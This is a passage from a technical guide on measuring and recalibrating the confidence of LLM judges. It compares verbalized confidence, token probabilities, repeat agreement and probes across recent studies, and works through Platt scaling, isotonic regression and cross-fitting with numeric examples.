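Repeated runs are useful only if the temperature is above zero. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, so every run should give the same answer. Above zero, the model divides its logits by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a lower temperature widens the gaps between them. With the logit difference of 1.4 from the earlier example, the judge picks A 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.7. If a judge writes only a letter, repeated runs just give a noisy estimate of a token probability that depends on the temperature.

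Running the judge repeatedly is more useful when it reasons first, because each run produces a new reasoning text. In the example where 60% of the reasoning favours A, enough runs would show the 60%, which the verdict token's probability in a single run does not. Repeated runs can also be used when the interface doesn't provide token probabilities.

With few runs, the estimate is imprecise. If the judge picks A 80% of the time, the share in ten runs has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Taking the majority also biases the estimate upward. A judge that picks A or B by tossing a coin has an average confidence of 0.62 over ten runs, because one side usually gets more than five votes by luck.

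Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one, and a judge that reasons has to write out its reasoning in full each time. Radharapu and colleagues tried 5 to 30 runs at temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and got the best results from ten runs at 0.7.

Repeating a prompt can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, had gpt-6-luna choose between tutors' answers on behalf of simulated students. They ran each prompt four times, and all four choices agreed for 73% to 79% of the prompts. Sampling added so little noise that more repeats would hardly have changed the results, but swapping the order of the two answers changed them much more.

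### Averaging over both orders

Averaging over both orders of the two answers removes part of a judge's bias towards the first answer, known as position bias. The developer runs the judge once with each answer first, converts both results to the probability that the same answer is better, and averages them.

Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y twice, once in each order. With X first, it picks X with confidence 0.90. With Y first, it picks Y with confidence 0.55, which means a probability of 0.45 for X. The two verdicts contradict each other, so we average the probabilities for X and get (0.90 + 0.45)/2 = 0.675. The combined verdict is X, with much less confidence than in the first run.

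One can also average the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the judge's log-odds for X are s + b when X comes first and s − b when it comes second, where b is the bias towards the first position, the average is s. In the example the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.20, so the average is 1.00, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The two methods give different results because a fixed change in log-odds has less effect on a probability near 0 or 1 than on one near 0.5.

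Puech and colleagues average log-odds over four prompts, covering both orders and both ways of assigning the labels A and B. If n of a prompt's four runs choose A, its log-odds are

ln((n + ½) / (4 − n + ½))

Adding a half to each count keeps the log-odds finite when the runs are unanimous. Four out of four becomes a probability of 0.9 and three out of four becomes 0.7, so the final confidence cannot exceed 0.9. The judge leaned towards the first answer by 0.24 to 0.48 in log-odds, depending on the group of simulated students, which would raise a probability of 50% to between 56% and 62%. It also leaned towards the label A, by 0.13 to 0.23. The 0.9 cap may have made both biases look smaller than they are.

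Averaging cancels these constant leans, but Puech and colleagues note that it doesn't remove disagreement specific to one comparison. For example, a judge might notice an error in Y only when Y comes second. Its probability for X could then be 0.95 in that order and 0.50 in the other, and averaging would give a value between them instead of the 0.95 that the error justifies. All four prompts favoured the same answer in only about 54% of the comparisons. Averaging also doesn't remove biases that are the same in both orders, such as a preference for longer answers.

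Averaging the probabilities from the two answer orders before choosing a verdict works better than choosing a verdict for each order and combining them. If the developer keeps only the two verdicts, contradictory ones cancel out, even when one had a higher probability. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods with Llama-3.1-8B, which could pick either answer or a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they combined the most likely verdict from each order, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first. The difference for GPT-4o was only 0.3 percentage points, presumably because its verdicts depended less on the order.

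A judge is sometimes equally sure of two contradictory verdicts. Yu and colleagues looked at pairs of passages where swapping the order reversed the judge's preference, and in about 75% of them its confidence was above 0.95 both times. Averaging the two runs brings the confidence for such pairs close to 0.5, which could not be predicted from either run alone.

Using both orders takes at least two runs. Someone already doing ten runs can do five in each order without adding any.

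### Probes on internal activations

With an open model, a developer can read the confidence from the judge's internal activations. Radharapu and colleagues do this with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer at the last token. They fit the weights to minimize the Brier score on verdicts already marked right or wrong. The judge runs only once per item, so the probe takes about a tenth of the compute that repeat agreement does.

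The probe had a much lower ECE than verbalized confidence on most of the data, but it had the advantage of training on data from about 23,000 labelled pairs, whereas Radharapu and colleagues did not recalibrate the stated numbers. On JudgeBench, the probe was not much better than verbalized confidence at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, and their AUROCs were within 0.025 of each other for six of the seven judges. Most of the probe's improvement in ECE could therefore come from the labels, and recalibrating the stated numbers with the same labels might produce much of the same improvement.

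The probe's confidence was also too low on RewardBench, where the judges were usually right. For a version of Llama 8B trained for judging, the probe's ECE there was 0.190, compared with 0.007 for verbalized confidence. A probe may also need retraining whenever the judge changes, because the same activations may no longer mean the same thing.

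## How well calibrated judges are, and which signal does better

Judges' raw confidence is usually too high. In recent studies with human labels, its ECE was between about 0.08 and 0.25, and often higher on hard questions. Verbalized confidence tends to have a lower ECE than token probabilities or repeat agreement, mostly because its numbers are less extreme. But it is not reliably better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, which matters more once a developer corrects the numbers.

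### How overconfident judges are

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged 2,700 claims from AggreFact, answering True or False and giving a confidence from 0 to 100. AggreFact is a collection of data sets in which people marked whether a source text supports each claim. With a plain prompt, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.080 for GPT-4o to 0.177 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

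Newer models were no better calibrated than older ones. The five models from late 2025 and early 2026 had an average ECE of 0.110, against 0.113 for the five earlier models. GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, had the same balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims), 81.3%, but GPT-5.4 had the higher ECE, at 0.127.

Warning judges about overconfidence made more difference to their calibration than using a newer model. Hsiao told the judges in the prompt that they had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and should look for reasons they might be wrong. This lowered the ECE of all ten judges. GPT-4.1 improved the most, from 0.112 to 0.040, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the least, from 0.131 to 0.119. Also asking the judges to argue for both answers before deciding did not lower ECE further on average, and it raised ECE by about 0.02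 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The warning also told the judges that they were especially overconfident when they answered False. This puts some knowledge of their errors into the prompt, so the same wording could help less, or even do harm, on a task where judges answer True too often.

Open models had somewhat larger calibration errors when they graded students' work. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on about 22,750 science answers from three data sets with existing human grades. Given a question and a student's answer, each model judged whether the answer satisfied one item from a marking scheme. The ECE of verbalized confidence averaged 0.197 for the three models with 4 to 20 billion parameters and 0.142 for the four with 70 to 120 billion. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest ECE, at 0.100. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025.

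For the larger models, verbalized confidence had an average Brier score of 0.202. The models were right about 75% of the time, so assigning a confidence of 0.75 to every verdict would have scored about 0.75 · 0.25 ≈ 0.19, which is slightly better. The stated confidences contained some information about which verdicts were right, but overconfidence raised the Brier score by more than that information lowered it. GPT-OSS-120B scored roughly the same as a constant confidence would have.

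Very small judges can do much worse. Afrin and Shihab asked eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters for the probability that an answer was correct, and compared those probabilities with answer keys for tasks ranging from arithmetic to summarization. The average Brier score was 0.414, whereas always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.250.

Tian and colleagues reported some of the highest calibration errors in August 2025, using the 350 pairs of answers in JudgeBench. The ECE of verbalized confidence averaged 0.33 across 14 judges and ranged from 0.118 for Qwen3-235B to 0.742 for Mistral-Nemo. JudgeBench is deliberately hard, which explains part of the difference from the other studies.

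The scoring rule may explain another part. Tian and colleagues may have counted a judge as right only if it chose correctly with the answers shown in both orders. They don't say so, but six of the 14 judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Counting unreadable replies as wrong could also have produced such scores.

Even if the two-order rule did apply, it can't account for all of the overconfidence. GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 63% and an ECE of 0.264, so its average confidence was about 0.90, assuming it was overconfident at every level. Under the rule, it got at most one of the two verdicts right on the remaining 37% of pairs, so its accuracy per verdict was between 63% and 82%, and its confidence was roughly 8 to 26 percentage points too high. The same calculation for Mistral-Nemo gives an excess of at least 34 points.

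### Verbalized confidence, repeat agreement and token probability

Tian and colleagues measured all three signals for eight of their judges. The table gives the ECE of each signal, along with the judge's accuracy when it wrote its confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | Verbalized | Repeat agreement | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
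| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 0.327 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 0.362 | 0.479 | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 0.474 | 0.543 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 0.570 | 0.674 | 0.661 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.742 | 0.689 | 0.646 |

Verbalized confidence had the lowest ECE for six of these eight judges and beat repeat agreement for nine of all 14. The doubt about the scoring rule matters less for this comparison than for the overall level of ECE. When a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, so a stricter rule adds about the same amount to each signal's ECE.

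The prompts help explain why repeat agreement and token probability gave GPT-4.1 such similar results. They required the judge to write its choice before its explanation, so a model that doesn't reason on its own chose without any prior reasoning. Agreement across ten runs is then only an estimate of the verdict token's probability. GPT-4.1 gave that token such a high probability that its runs nearly always agreed, and its average confidence was about 0.98 with either signal. Log loss heavily penalizes unanimous runs when the verdict is wrong, and GPT-4.1's log loss was 6.04 with repeat agreement, compared with 0.85 with verbalized confidence.

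Repeat agreement had a lower ECE than verbalized confidence for three models that reason before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained on its output. For DeepSeek-R1, much of the improvement came from better verdicts. The majority verdict of ten runs was right on 85% of the pairs, compared with 77% for a single run. But verbalized confidence did better for o3-mini, which also reasons, with an ECE of 0.160 compared with 0.185 for repeat agreement.

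DeepSeek-R1's low ECE with token probabilities is harder to explain, because these probabilities were of little use on the same benchmark for most of the reasoning judges in Radharapu and colleagues' study.

Tian and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several models. A simple majority vote was right on 80% of the pairs, with an ECE of 0.108, lower than the verbalized ECE of any single judge. When Qwen3-235B read the other models' verdicts and explanations before deciding, accuracy was 86% and the ECE was 0.064. But with GPT-4o as the final judge, the ECE was 0.441, worse than the 0.393 it had on its own.

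Verbalized confidence also had the lowest ECE in the grading study, for both model sizes and on all three data sets. The table shows averages over the data sets for the smaller and larger models Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested.

| Signal | ECE, smaller | ECE, larger | Brier, smaller | Brier, larger | AUROC, smaller | AUROC, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.197 | 0.142 | 0.252 | 0.202 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
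| Repeat agreement | 0.240 | 0.221 | 0.255 | 0.230 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Token probability | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.245 | 0.244 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The problem with repeat agreement was that the runs hardly ever disagreed. Of the verdicts from five runs, 89.5% were unanimous, 6.1% had a four-to-one majority and 4.5% had three votes to two. The average confidence was therefore

0.895 · 1 + 0.061 · 0.8 + 0.045 · 0.6 ≈ 0.97

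The majority verdicts were right about 74% of the time, and the gap of 0.23 between confidence and accuracy accounts for essentially all of the average ECE of 0.229. For the larger models, repeat agreement was also the worst of the three signals at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

Verbalized confidence looks weaker on the other measures. Token probability had a slightly better Brier score for the smaller models. For the larger models, it had a higher AUROC on two of the three data sets, and its Brier score was poor because the probabilities were consistently too high, which recalibration can correct. Token probability was also better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones in Jung and colleagues' 2024 test of GPT-4-turbo.

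The ECE of verbalized confidence also depends on the formula that converts the judge's rating into a probability. The graders gave a rating from 1 to 10, and Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues subtracted 1 and divided by 9, so a rating of 8 became 0.78. Dividing by 10 would have made it 0.80. The difference is small, but the lower number gives an overconfident judge a lower ECE.

Reasoning had no consistent effect on the calibration of verbalized confidence. The version of Qwen3-80B that reasons at length had a lower ECE than the ordinary version on long chemistry answers (0.142 against 0.197), but a higher one on both sets of short answers. Changing GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort between low, medium and high moved its ECE by less than 0.01.

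### A comparison on Chatbot Arena questions

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (March 2026) compared a judge's stated probability that answer A is better with its token probability for A. The test used 490 pairs of answers to questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The table groups the pairs by the probability of A and shows how often A won in each group.

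| Probability of A | Stated, average | A won | Token, average | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap over the five bins is 0.12 for the stated probabilities and 0.27 for the token probabilities. These averages weight every bin equally, so they are not ECEs. Weighting the bins by size would probably make the token probabilities look worse, because most of them fell in the two outer bins, where the gaps are about 0.29 and 0.37. No bin of stated probabilities has a gap above 0.23.

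Neither signal is reliable in the middle of the range. A won less often when its stated probability was around 0.69 than when it was around 0.43. Without the number of pairs in each bin, we can't tell whether this is more than noise.

The paper also leaves unclear which judge it tested and where the labels came from. Its main judge is GPT-5, but according to Hsiao, OpenAI's interface doesn't return token probabilities for that model, so the test probably used a different one. The winner is determined by the data set's quality score for each answer, and the paper doesn't say whether people or a model produced those scores. The result is evidence that stated probabilities can be less extreme and closer to a reference, but it doesn't show how often people would agree with the judge.

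In the same paper, the judge gave an interval along with each score from 0 to 100. The interval was supposed to contain the reference score 95% of the time, but did so only 74% of the time.

Hsiao argues that verbalized confidence has overtaken token probabilities on recent OpenAI models. On summaries rated by experts, verbalized confidence agreed more closely with the experts' ranking in each successive model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while a mean score weighted by token probabilities showed no such trend. Hsiao did not compare calibration, though, and a mean score is not a confidence, so these results don't show which signal better estimates the probability that a verdict is right.

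### Score gaps as confidence

A judge that scores answers one at a time gives no confidence in a comparison, but the gap between two scores can be used as a measure of confidence. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) tested this with human votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Eight open models each judged about 25,000 comparisons between chatbots, grading both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, in both orders. The gap s is the average difference between the two answers' grades.

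Larger gaps went with more human agreement. In comparisons where both the person and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time when the gap was smallest and 85% of the time when it was above 4. Kargi and Salinas turned the gap into a probability with a logistic curve:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

The parameter β controls how quickly the probability rises with the gap. Fitting β to the human votes gave values between 0.36 and 0.60, depending on the judge. For Qwen3-32B it was 0.50, so a gap of 2 points gives a probability of 0.73. With β = 1, the same gap would give 0.88.

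Fitting β to human votes lowered Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, so the lower figure doesn't measure the judge's raw confidence. The 0.14 depends on an arbitrary choice of β = 1, because the judge never stated a probability. Qwen3-32B had the lowest ECE of the eight judges, but its result shows that one fitted parameter can sometimes be enough to turn score gaps into good probabilities of a human preference.

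The calibrated probabilities also gave more accurate leaderboards. Leaderboards often rate models on the Elo scale, where a model that wins a share w of its comparisons against another is ahead by

400 · log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

Suppose people prefer model X to model Y 70% of the time, which puts X ahead by 147 Elo points. A judge might give X a higher score in 85% of the comparisons, often by a small margin. If every higher score counts as a full win, X is ahead by 301 points. Counting a narrow win as, say, 0.55 of a win brings the estimate closer to the human one.

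Kargi and Salinas tested this on 55 chatbots, leaving each one out in turn when fitting β. Averaged over the eight judges, the error in a chatbot's rating fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points. The order of the chatbots hardly changed, because the full-win method's main fault was spreading the ratings too far apart.

They also used split conformal prediction to put an interval around each new chatbot's rating. This method needs a set of chatbots with known human ratings. For each one, it divides the size of the judge's error by the standard error of the judge-based rating, and then finds a value q that about 90% of the results don't exceed. The interval for a new chatbot is

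judge-based rating ± q · standard error

With 27 chatbots in the set, q is the 26th smallest result. Depending on the judge, the 90% intervals were typically 132 to 261 Elo points wide with full wins and 74 to 143 points wide with calibrated probabilities. The narrower intervals still contained the human rating at least 92% of the time for every judge. The method needs no votes on the new chatbot, but its guarantee assumes that the new chatbot is similar to the earlier ones.

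### How the method of comparison can change the winner

Even with the same model, answers and labels, the prompt used to read the token probability can change which of two signals does better. In their experiment on prompts, Kim and Kang also compared each answer's token probability with its verbalized confidence, for 20 combinations of model and data set. They read the token probability both after the bare question and after the original prompt that had produced the answer. Switching between the two changed which signal had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations. It also changed which had the higher AUROC in 8, counting only changes too large to attribute to chance.

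The change in ECE has a simple cause. The average token probability was about 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, so which was closer to the truth depended on how often the model was right. Suppose verbalized confidence averages 0.85, and each signal is consistently too high or too low, so that ECE equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy:

| Accuracy | ECE, verbalized | ECE, token after bare question | ECE, token after original prompt |
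|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

At 60% accuracy, verbalized confidence does better than the token probability measured after the bare question but worse than the one measured after the original prompt. At 30% accuracy, it does worse than both. A study of hard questions could therefore reach a different conclusion from a study of easy ones, even if the model's confidence were the same in both.

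The marking rule can have the same effect. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. The stricter rule changed the difference in ECE between the signals by 0.181 on average when they read the token probability after the bare question, but by only 0.005 when they read it after the original prompt, where both signals were already too high. Using a different ECE estimator changed the difference by at most 0.027 in either case.

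The AUROC results are more worrying for anyone who plans to recalibrate, since they mean the prompt changed how the answers ranked by confidence as well as the level of confidence. On average, the original prompt raised the AUROC of token probability from well below that of verbalized confidence (0.70) to slightly above it. Most of the change came from the prompt's instruction, and moving the point where the answer began made little difference.

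Judges that reply with A or B are probably less sensitive to this. When the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, which signal had the higher AUROC never changed, and the effect on ECE was 0.057 or less for four of the five models. It was still large for Qwen3.5-9B, at 0.148 on one data set and 0.343 on the other.

Kim and Kang also asked the models how confident they were in answers they had not written themselves, which is closer to what a judge does. On average, the models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of the pairs, and gave the wrong one more in 22%. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so stronger judges may do better.

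### Which signal to try first

Verbalized confidence is the best signal to try first. It takes one call, works with every interface, and had the lowest ECE in the grading study and for most of the judges on JudgeBench. When the judge compares two answers, the prompt can ask directly for the probability that one is better, and a warning about overconfidence is easy to add.

Token probabilities are also worth recording if the interface returns them and the judge answers without reasoning. They need no extra calls and sometimes rank verdicts better. But they are becoming harder to get. Hsiao reports that Google's Gemini models stopped returning them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Repeat agreement is worth the extra calls mainly for a judge that reasons, partly because the majority verdict may be more accurate.

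The choice of signal should depend on how each performs after recalibration. A signal with a high raw ECE may only need its numbers lowered, and can then beat one that was better calibrated at the start. A developer can fit a correction for each signal on one part of the labelled sample and compare the corrected signals' Brier scores or log losses on the rest. The comparison should use the same verdicts and human labels for every signal, and the prompt that the judge will use in practice.

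Only large differences can be detected with a small sample. With 200 labelled verdicts, of which 50 are wrong, an AUROC of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.04. The 0.01 difference between verbalized confidence and token probability for the larger graders would be far too small to detect, so it makes sense to use whichever signal is cheaper.

The test should also cover the languages the judge will work in. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the signals on multiple-choice questions in English and several African languages. In English, their ECEs were essentially equal. In the African languages, verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.561 and token probability 0.429. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this difference, although the models were again answering questions, not judging.

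The test is worth repeating with each new model, even one from the same company, because calibration can get worse, as Hsiao's results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 show.

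## Fitting the correction on human-labelled data

To recalibrate a judge, a developer fits a function to the raw confidences p and outcomes y in the labelled sample, then applies it to unlabelled verdicts. As before, y is 1 if the human label agrees with the verdict and 0 if not.

The methods differ mainly in how flexible the correction function is. Platt scaling has two parameters and is usually safer with one or two hundred labels. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, but it usually needs more labels, and with very few it can make calibration worse.

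### Platt scaling and its relatives

Platt scaling works on the log-odds of the raw confidence:

corrected confidence = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns log-odds back into a probability. The parameter a shrinks or stretches the log-odds, and b shifts them all by the same amount. When a = 1 and b = 0, the correction leaves p unchanged.

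An overconfident judge typically needs a value of a below 1. With a = 0.4 and b = 0, a confidence of 0.95 has its log-odds multiplied by 0.4, from 2.94 to 1.18, which gives a corrected confidence of 0.76. The same correction changes 0.80 to 0.64.

The developer chooses the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the labelled sample. This is logistic regression with one input, so any statistics package can do it. The average corrected confidence then equals the agreement rate in the sample. If the judge uses only two confidence values, the fit also reproduces the agreement rate at each of them. For the 150 verdicts used earlier to explain ECE, a = 0.34 and b = 0.10 turn 0.9 into 0.70 and 0.6 into 0.56, which are the agreement rates at those two values.

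Platt scaling fails when the true curve has a shape that its formula can't produce. Suppose people agree with 60% of the judge's verdicts at every confidence up to 0.9, and with 90% of those above it. No choice of a and b fits both the flat stretch and the jump. More labels don't fix this, because they only make the estimates of a and b more precise.

A stated confidence of 1.0 also causes trouble because its log-odds are infinite. Developers replace it with a number just below 1, and the corrected confidence depends on which number they choose. With a = 0.4 and b = 0, treating 1.0 as 0.99 gives a corrected confidence of 0.86, and treating it as 0.999 gives 0.94. If a judge often writes "100%", it helps to check separately how often those verdicts agree with the human labels.

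In a small sample, the right verdicts may all happen to have higher confidence than the wrong ones. The log loss then keeps falling as a grows, and the fitted curve turns into a step from 0 to 1. A small penalty on extreme values of a prevents this.

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b = 0. The temperature is 1/a, so a = 0.4 is a temperature of 2.5. It needs the fewest labels because it has only one parameter, but it always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. If a judge's log-odds for whichever answer comes first are always 0.5 too high, Platt scaling can correct this with b = −0.5, whereas temperature scaling can only make every probability more or less extreme. Temperature scaling also can't lower a confidence of 0.7 to 0.4 if people agree with only 40% of the verdicts given at that confidence.

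Beta calibration has separate slopes for the two ends of the scale:

corrected probability = σ(a₀ · ln p − a₁ · ln(1 − p) + c)

The first term dominates near 0, so a₀ sets the correction there, and a₁ sets it near 1. If the two slopes are equal, the formula reduces to Platt scaling. For example, if p is the judge's probability that the first answer is better, then a₀ = 1, a₁ = 0.4 and c = 0.42 change 0.95 to 0.83 and 0.05 to 0.07, and leave 0.50 at 0.50. This would suit a judge that is overconfident when it picks the first answer but whose confidence is nearly right when it picks the second.

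The extra slope is of little use when p is the judge's confidence in its choice between two answers, because p is then never below 0.5. Over that range ln p varies only from −0.69 to 0, so the labels contain little information about a₀. Beta calibration can also produce extreme slopes when there are few labels, so *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) adds a penalty that pulls the three parameters towards the values that leave p unchanged.

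### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw confidence never means a lower chance of agreement. Among all functions g that never decrease, it picks the one that minimizes

Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(pᵢ))²

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this function exactly. It sorts the verdicts by confidence and starts with each label as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher average than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block the average of all its labels. It stops when the averages no longer decrease from one block to the next.

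Suppose a labelled sample has eight verdicts with confidences 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and their labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. The label at 0.65 is 1 and the label at 0.75 is 0, which is a fall. Merging them gives both 0.5. The block before them is 0, so the order is now fine.
2. The label at 0.85 is 1 and the label at 0.90 is 0. Merging them gives 0.5.
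3. The block at 0.80 still has the value 1, which is higher than 0.5. Merging it with the other two gives all three (1 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67.
4. The labels at 0.95 and 0.99 are both 1, so nothing else changes.

The table compares the result with Platt scaling fitted to the same eight labels, which gives a = 0.87 and b = −0.90.

| Raw confidence | Label | Isotonic | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
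| 0.65 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Average 0.805 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Both methods lower the average confidence from 0.805 to 0.625, the share of verdicts that people agreed with. Isotonic regression always makes the average fitted confidence equal this share, because merging blocks replaces their labels with the labels' average, which leaves the total unchanged.

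The values at the two ends are much less trustworthy. The 0 comes from one label and the 1 from two. If people agreed with only half of such verdicts, they would still agree with both a quarter of the time. But the fitted function assigns a probability of 1 to every future verdict with confidence of 0.95 or more, and a single wrong verdict among them makes the log loss infinite.

The usual remedy is to clip the corrected values to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99. This keeps the log loss finite, but 0.99 is still far more confidence than two labels can support. Replacing k agreements out of n in the end blocks with (k + 1)/(n + 2) is more cautious. In the example, this turns the 0 into 0.33 and the 1 into 0.75, and a block would need 98 agreements out of 98 to reach 0.99.

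Isotonic regression also creates ties. Verdicts with raw confidences of 0.80 and 0.90 both end up at 0.67. Someone who uses confidence to choose which verdicts a person reviews can break the ties with the raw values.

### Testing the correction on new labels

A fitted correction nearly always looks good on the labels used to fit it. Isotonic regression sets the corrected confidence in each block to that block's agreement rate, so its ECE on those labels is zero if each block is a bin. The Brier score of the eight verdicts falls from 0.233 to 0.146.

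We can see how misleading this is by leaving out each verdict in turn, fitting isotonic regression to the other seven, and predicting the label of the one left out by interpolating between neighbouring confidences. When we leave out the verdict at 0.90, the verdicts around it (0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) all have the label 1, so the correction assigns 0.90 a probability of 1, but the person disagreed with that verdict. Over all eight verdicts, the Brier score is 0.417, worse than the raw confidence's score and much worse than the 0.250 from always answering 0.5.

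A developer with plenty of labels can fit the correction on one part and test it on the rest. With fewer, cross-fitting makes better use of them:

1. Divide the labelled sample at random into five parts.
2. Fit the correction on four parts and apply it to the fifth.
3. Repeat until every part has been the fifth one once.
4. Score all the predictions together, then fit the final correction on the whole sample.

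In the test, each verdict's prediction comes from a correction fitted without that verdict's label, while the final correction is fitted on all the labels. The test slightly underestimates how well the final correction works, because each correction it evaluates was fitted on only four fifths of the labels.

Related items should stay in the same part of the split. SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, has 1,600 summaries but only 100 source articles. A random split would put summaries of the same article in both parts, so the test would not measure how well the correction works on new articles.

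The test can also show when a gain in discrimination is only apparent. For the eight verdicts, isotonic regression raises the AUROC of the raw confidence from 0.73 to 0.83. This happens because the algorithm creates ties where the labels in this sample happened to be in the wrong order, and AUROC counts a tied pair as half correct.

Isotonic regression, like the strictly increasing maps discussed earlier, can't separate verdicts in any new way, because any threshold on the corrected confidence accepts the same verdicts as some threshold on the raw confidence. Better separation requires a better signal or extra information about the items, such as their topic.

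A correction can change which answer wins. If p is the probability that answer A is better, a negative intercept b in Platt scaling may lower p from 0.55 to 0.43, which changes the verdict from A to B. This can improve accuracy when the judge is biased towards A.

### Scores from 1 to 5

Many judges give an answer a score instead of a verdict, and people score the same answers on the same scale. The correction then predicts a human score instead of a probability. Isotonic regression needs no change except that y is now the human score. For Platt scaling, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, first rescale human scores to run from 0 to 1. After fitting, the predicted score for a judge score j is

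1 + 4 · σ(A · j + B)

A straight line is an even simpler correction. In *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) fit both linear and isotonic corrections as part of estimating an average.

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used isotonic regression in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, a study comparing ten models with the diagnoses doctors had made on the ward at a South African public hospital. Pairs of specialists worked out reference diagnoses for 300 patients, but scoring every model's answer would have taken more than 10,000 evaluations, so a jury of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) did the scoring instead. The jury scored each answer from 1 to 5 on the diagnosis, the list of alternative diagnoses, the reasoning and patient safety.

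The jury was about one point stricter than the specialists. To correct this, Bassett and colleagues used 330 evaluations by the specialist panels (300 of model answers and 30 of ward diagnoses). They fitted twelve isotonic maps, one for each combination of juror and score type, tested them with five-fold cross-validation, and then refitted them on the full sample.

The correction removed the average difference from the specialists' scores, but it also compressed the scores. On a composite of three scores, the gap between the best model, GPT-5.1, and the ward diagnoses fell from 0.85 points to 0.44. The study's measure of the range from best to worst fell from 29% to 13%. Bassett and colleagues explain that the correction raised the scores but could not raise any above 5.

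Averaging is probably another reason, besides a ceiling. Isotonic regression predicts the average human score for answers with a given judge score, and averages vary less than individual scores. The weaker the relation between judge and human scores, the closer the predictions are to the overall mean. Here the rank correlation between jury and panel was 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.52 for safety. Human scores were noisy too. When a second panel of specialists scored 30 of the same answers without seeing the patients' records, the correlation between the two panels' diagnosis scores was only 0.40.

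Compression makes bad answers harder to find. Before the correction, between 10% and 18% of each model's answers had a composite score below 2. Afterwards, no model had more than 2% of its answers below 2.5, although the answers were just as dangerous as before. An answer with a predicted average of 3.2 can still have a sizeable chance of getting a 1 or a 2 from the specialists. A correction fitted to predict the probability that the panel gives a 1 or 2 would be better for finding those answers.

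A correction that preserves the order of individual answers can still change the order of models' average scores. On a composite of all four scores, Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 3.27 and GPT-5 Mini 3.26 before the correction, but 3.97 and 3.99 afterwards. This can happen because a nonlinear correction can raise one model's mix of high and low scores more than another's. These differences are too small to matter, but similar reversals could affect a close leaderboard.

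### Matching the spread of human scores

Subasic and colleagues propose quantile matching, which avoids compression by giving the judge's scores the same distribution as the human ones. If F_J(j) is the share of judge scores at or below j, and F_H is the same for human scores, then

corrected score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

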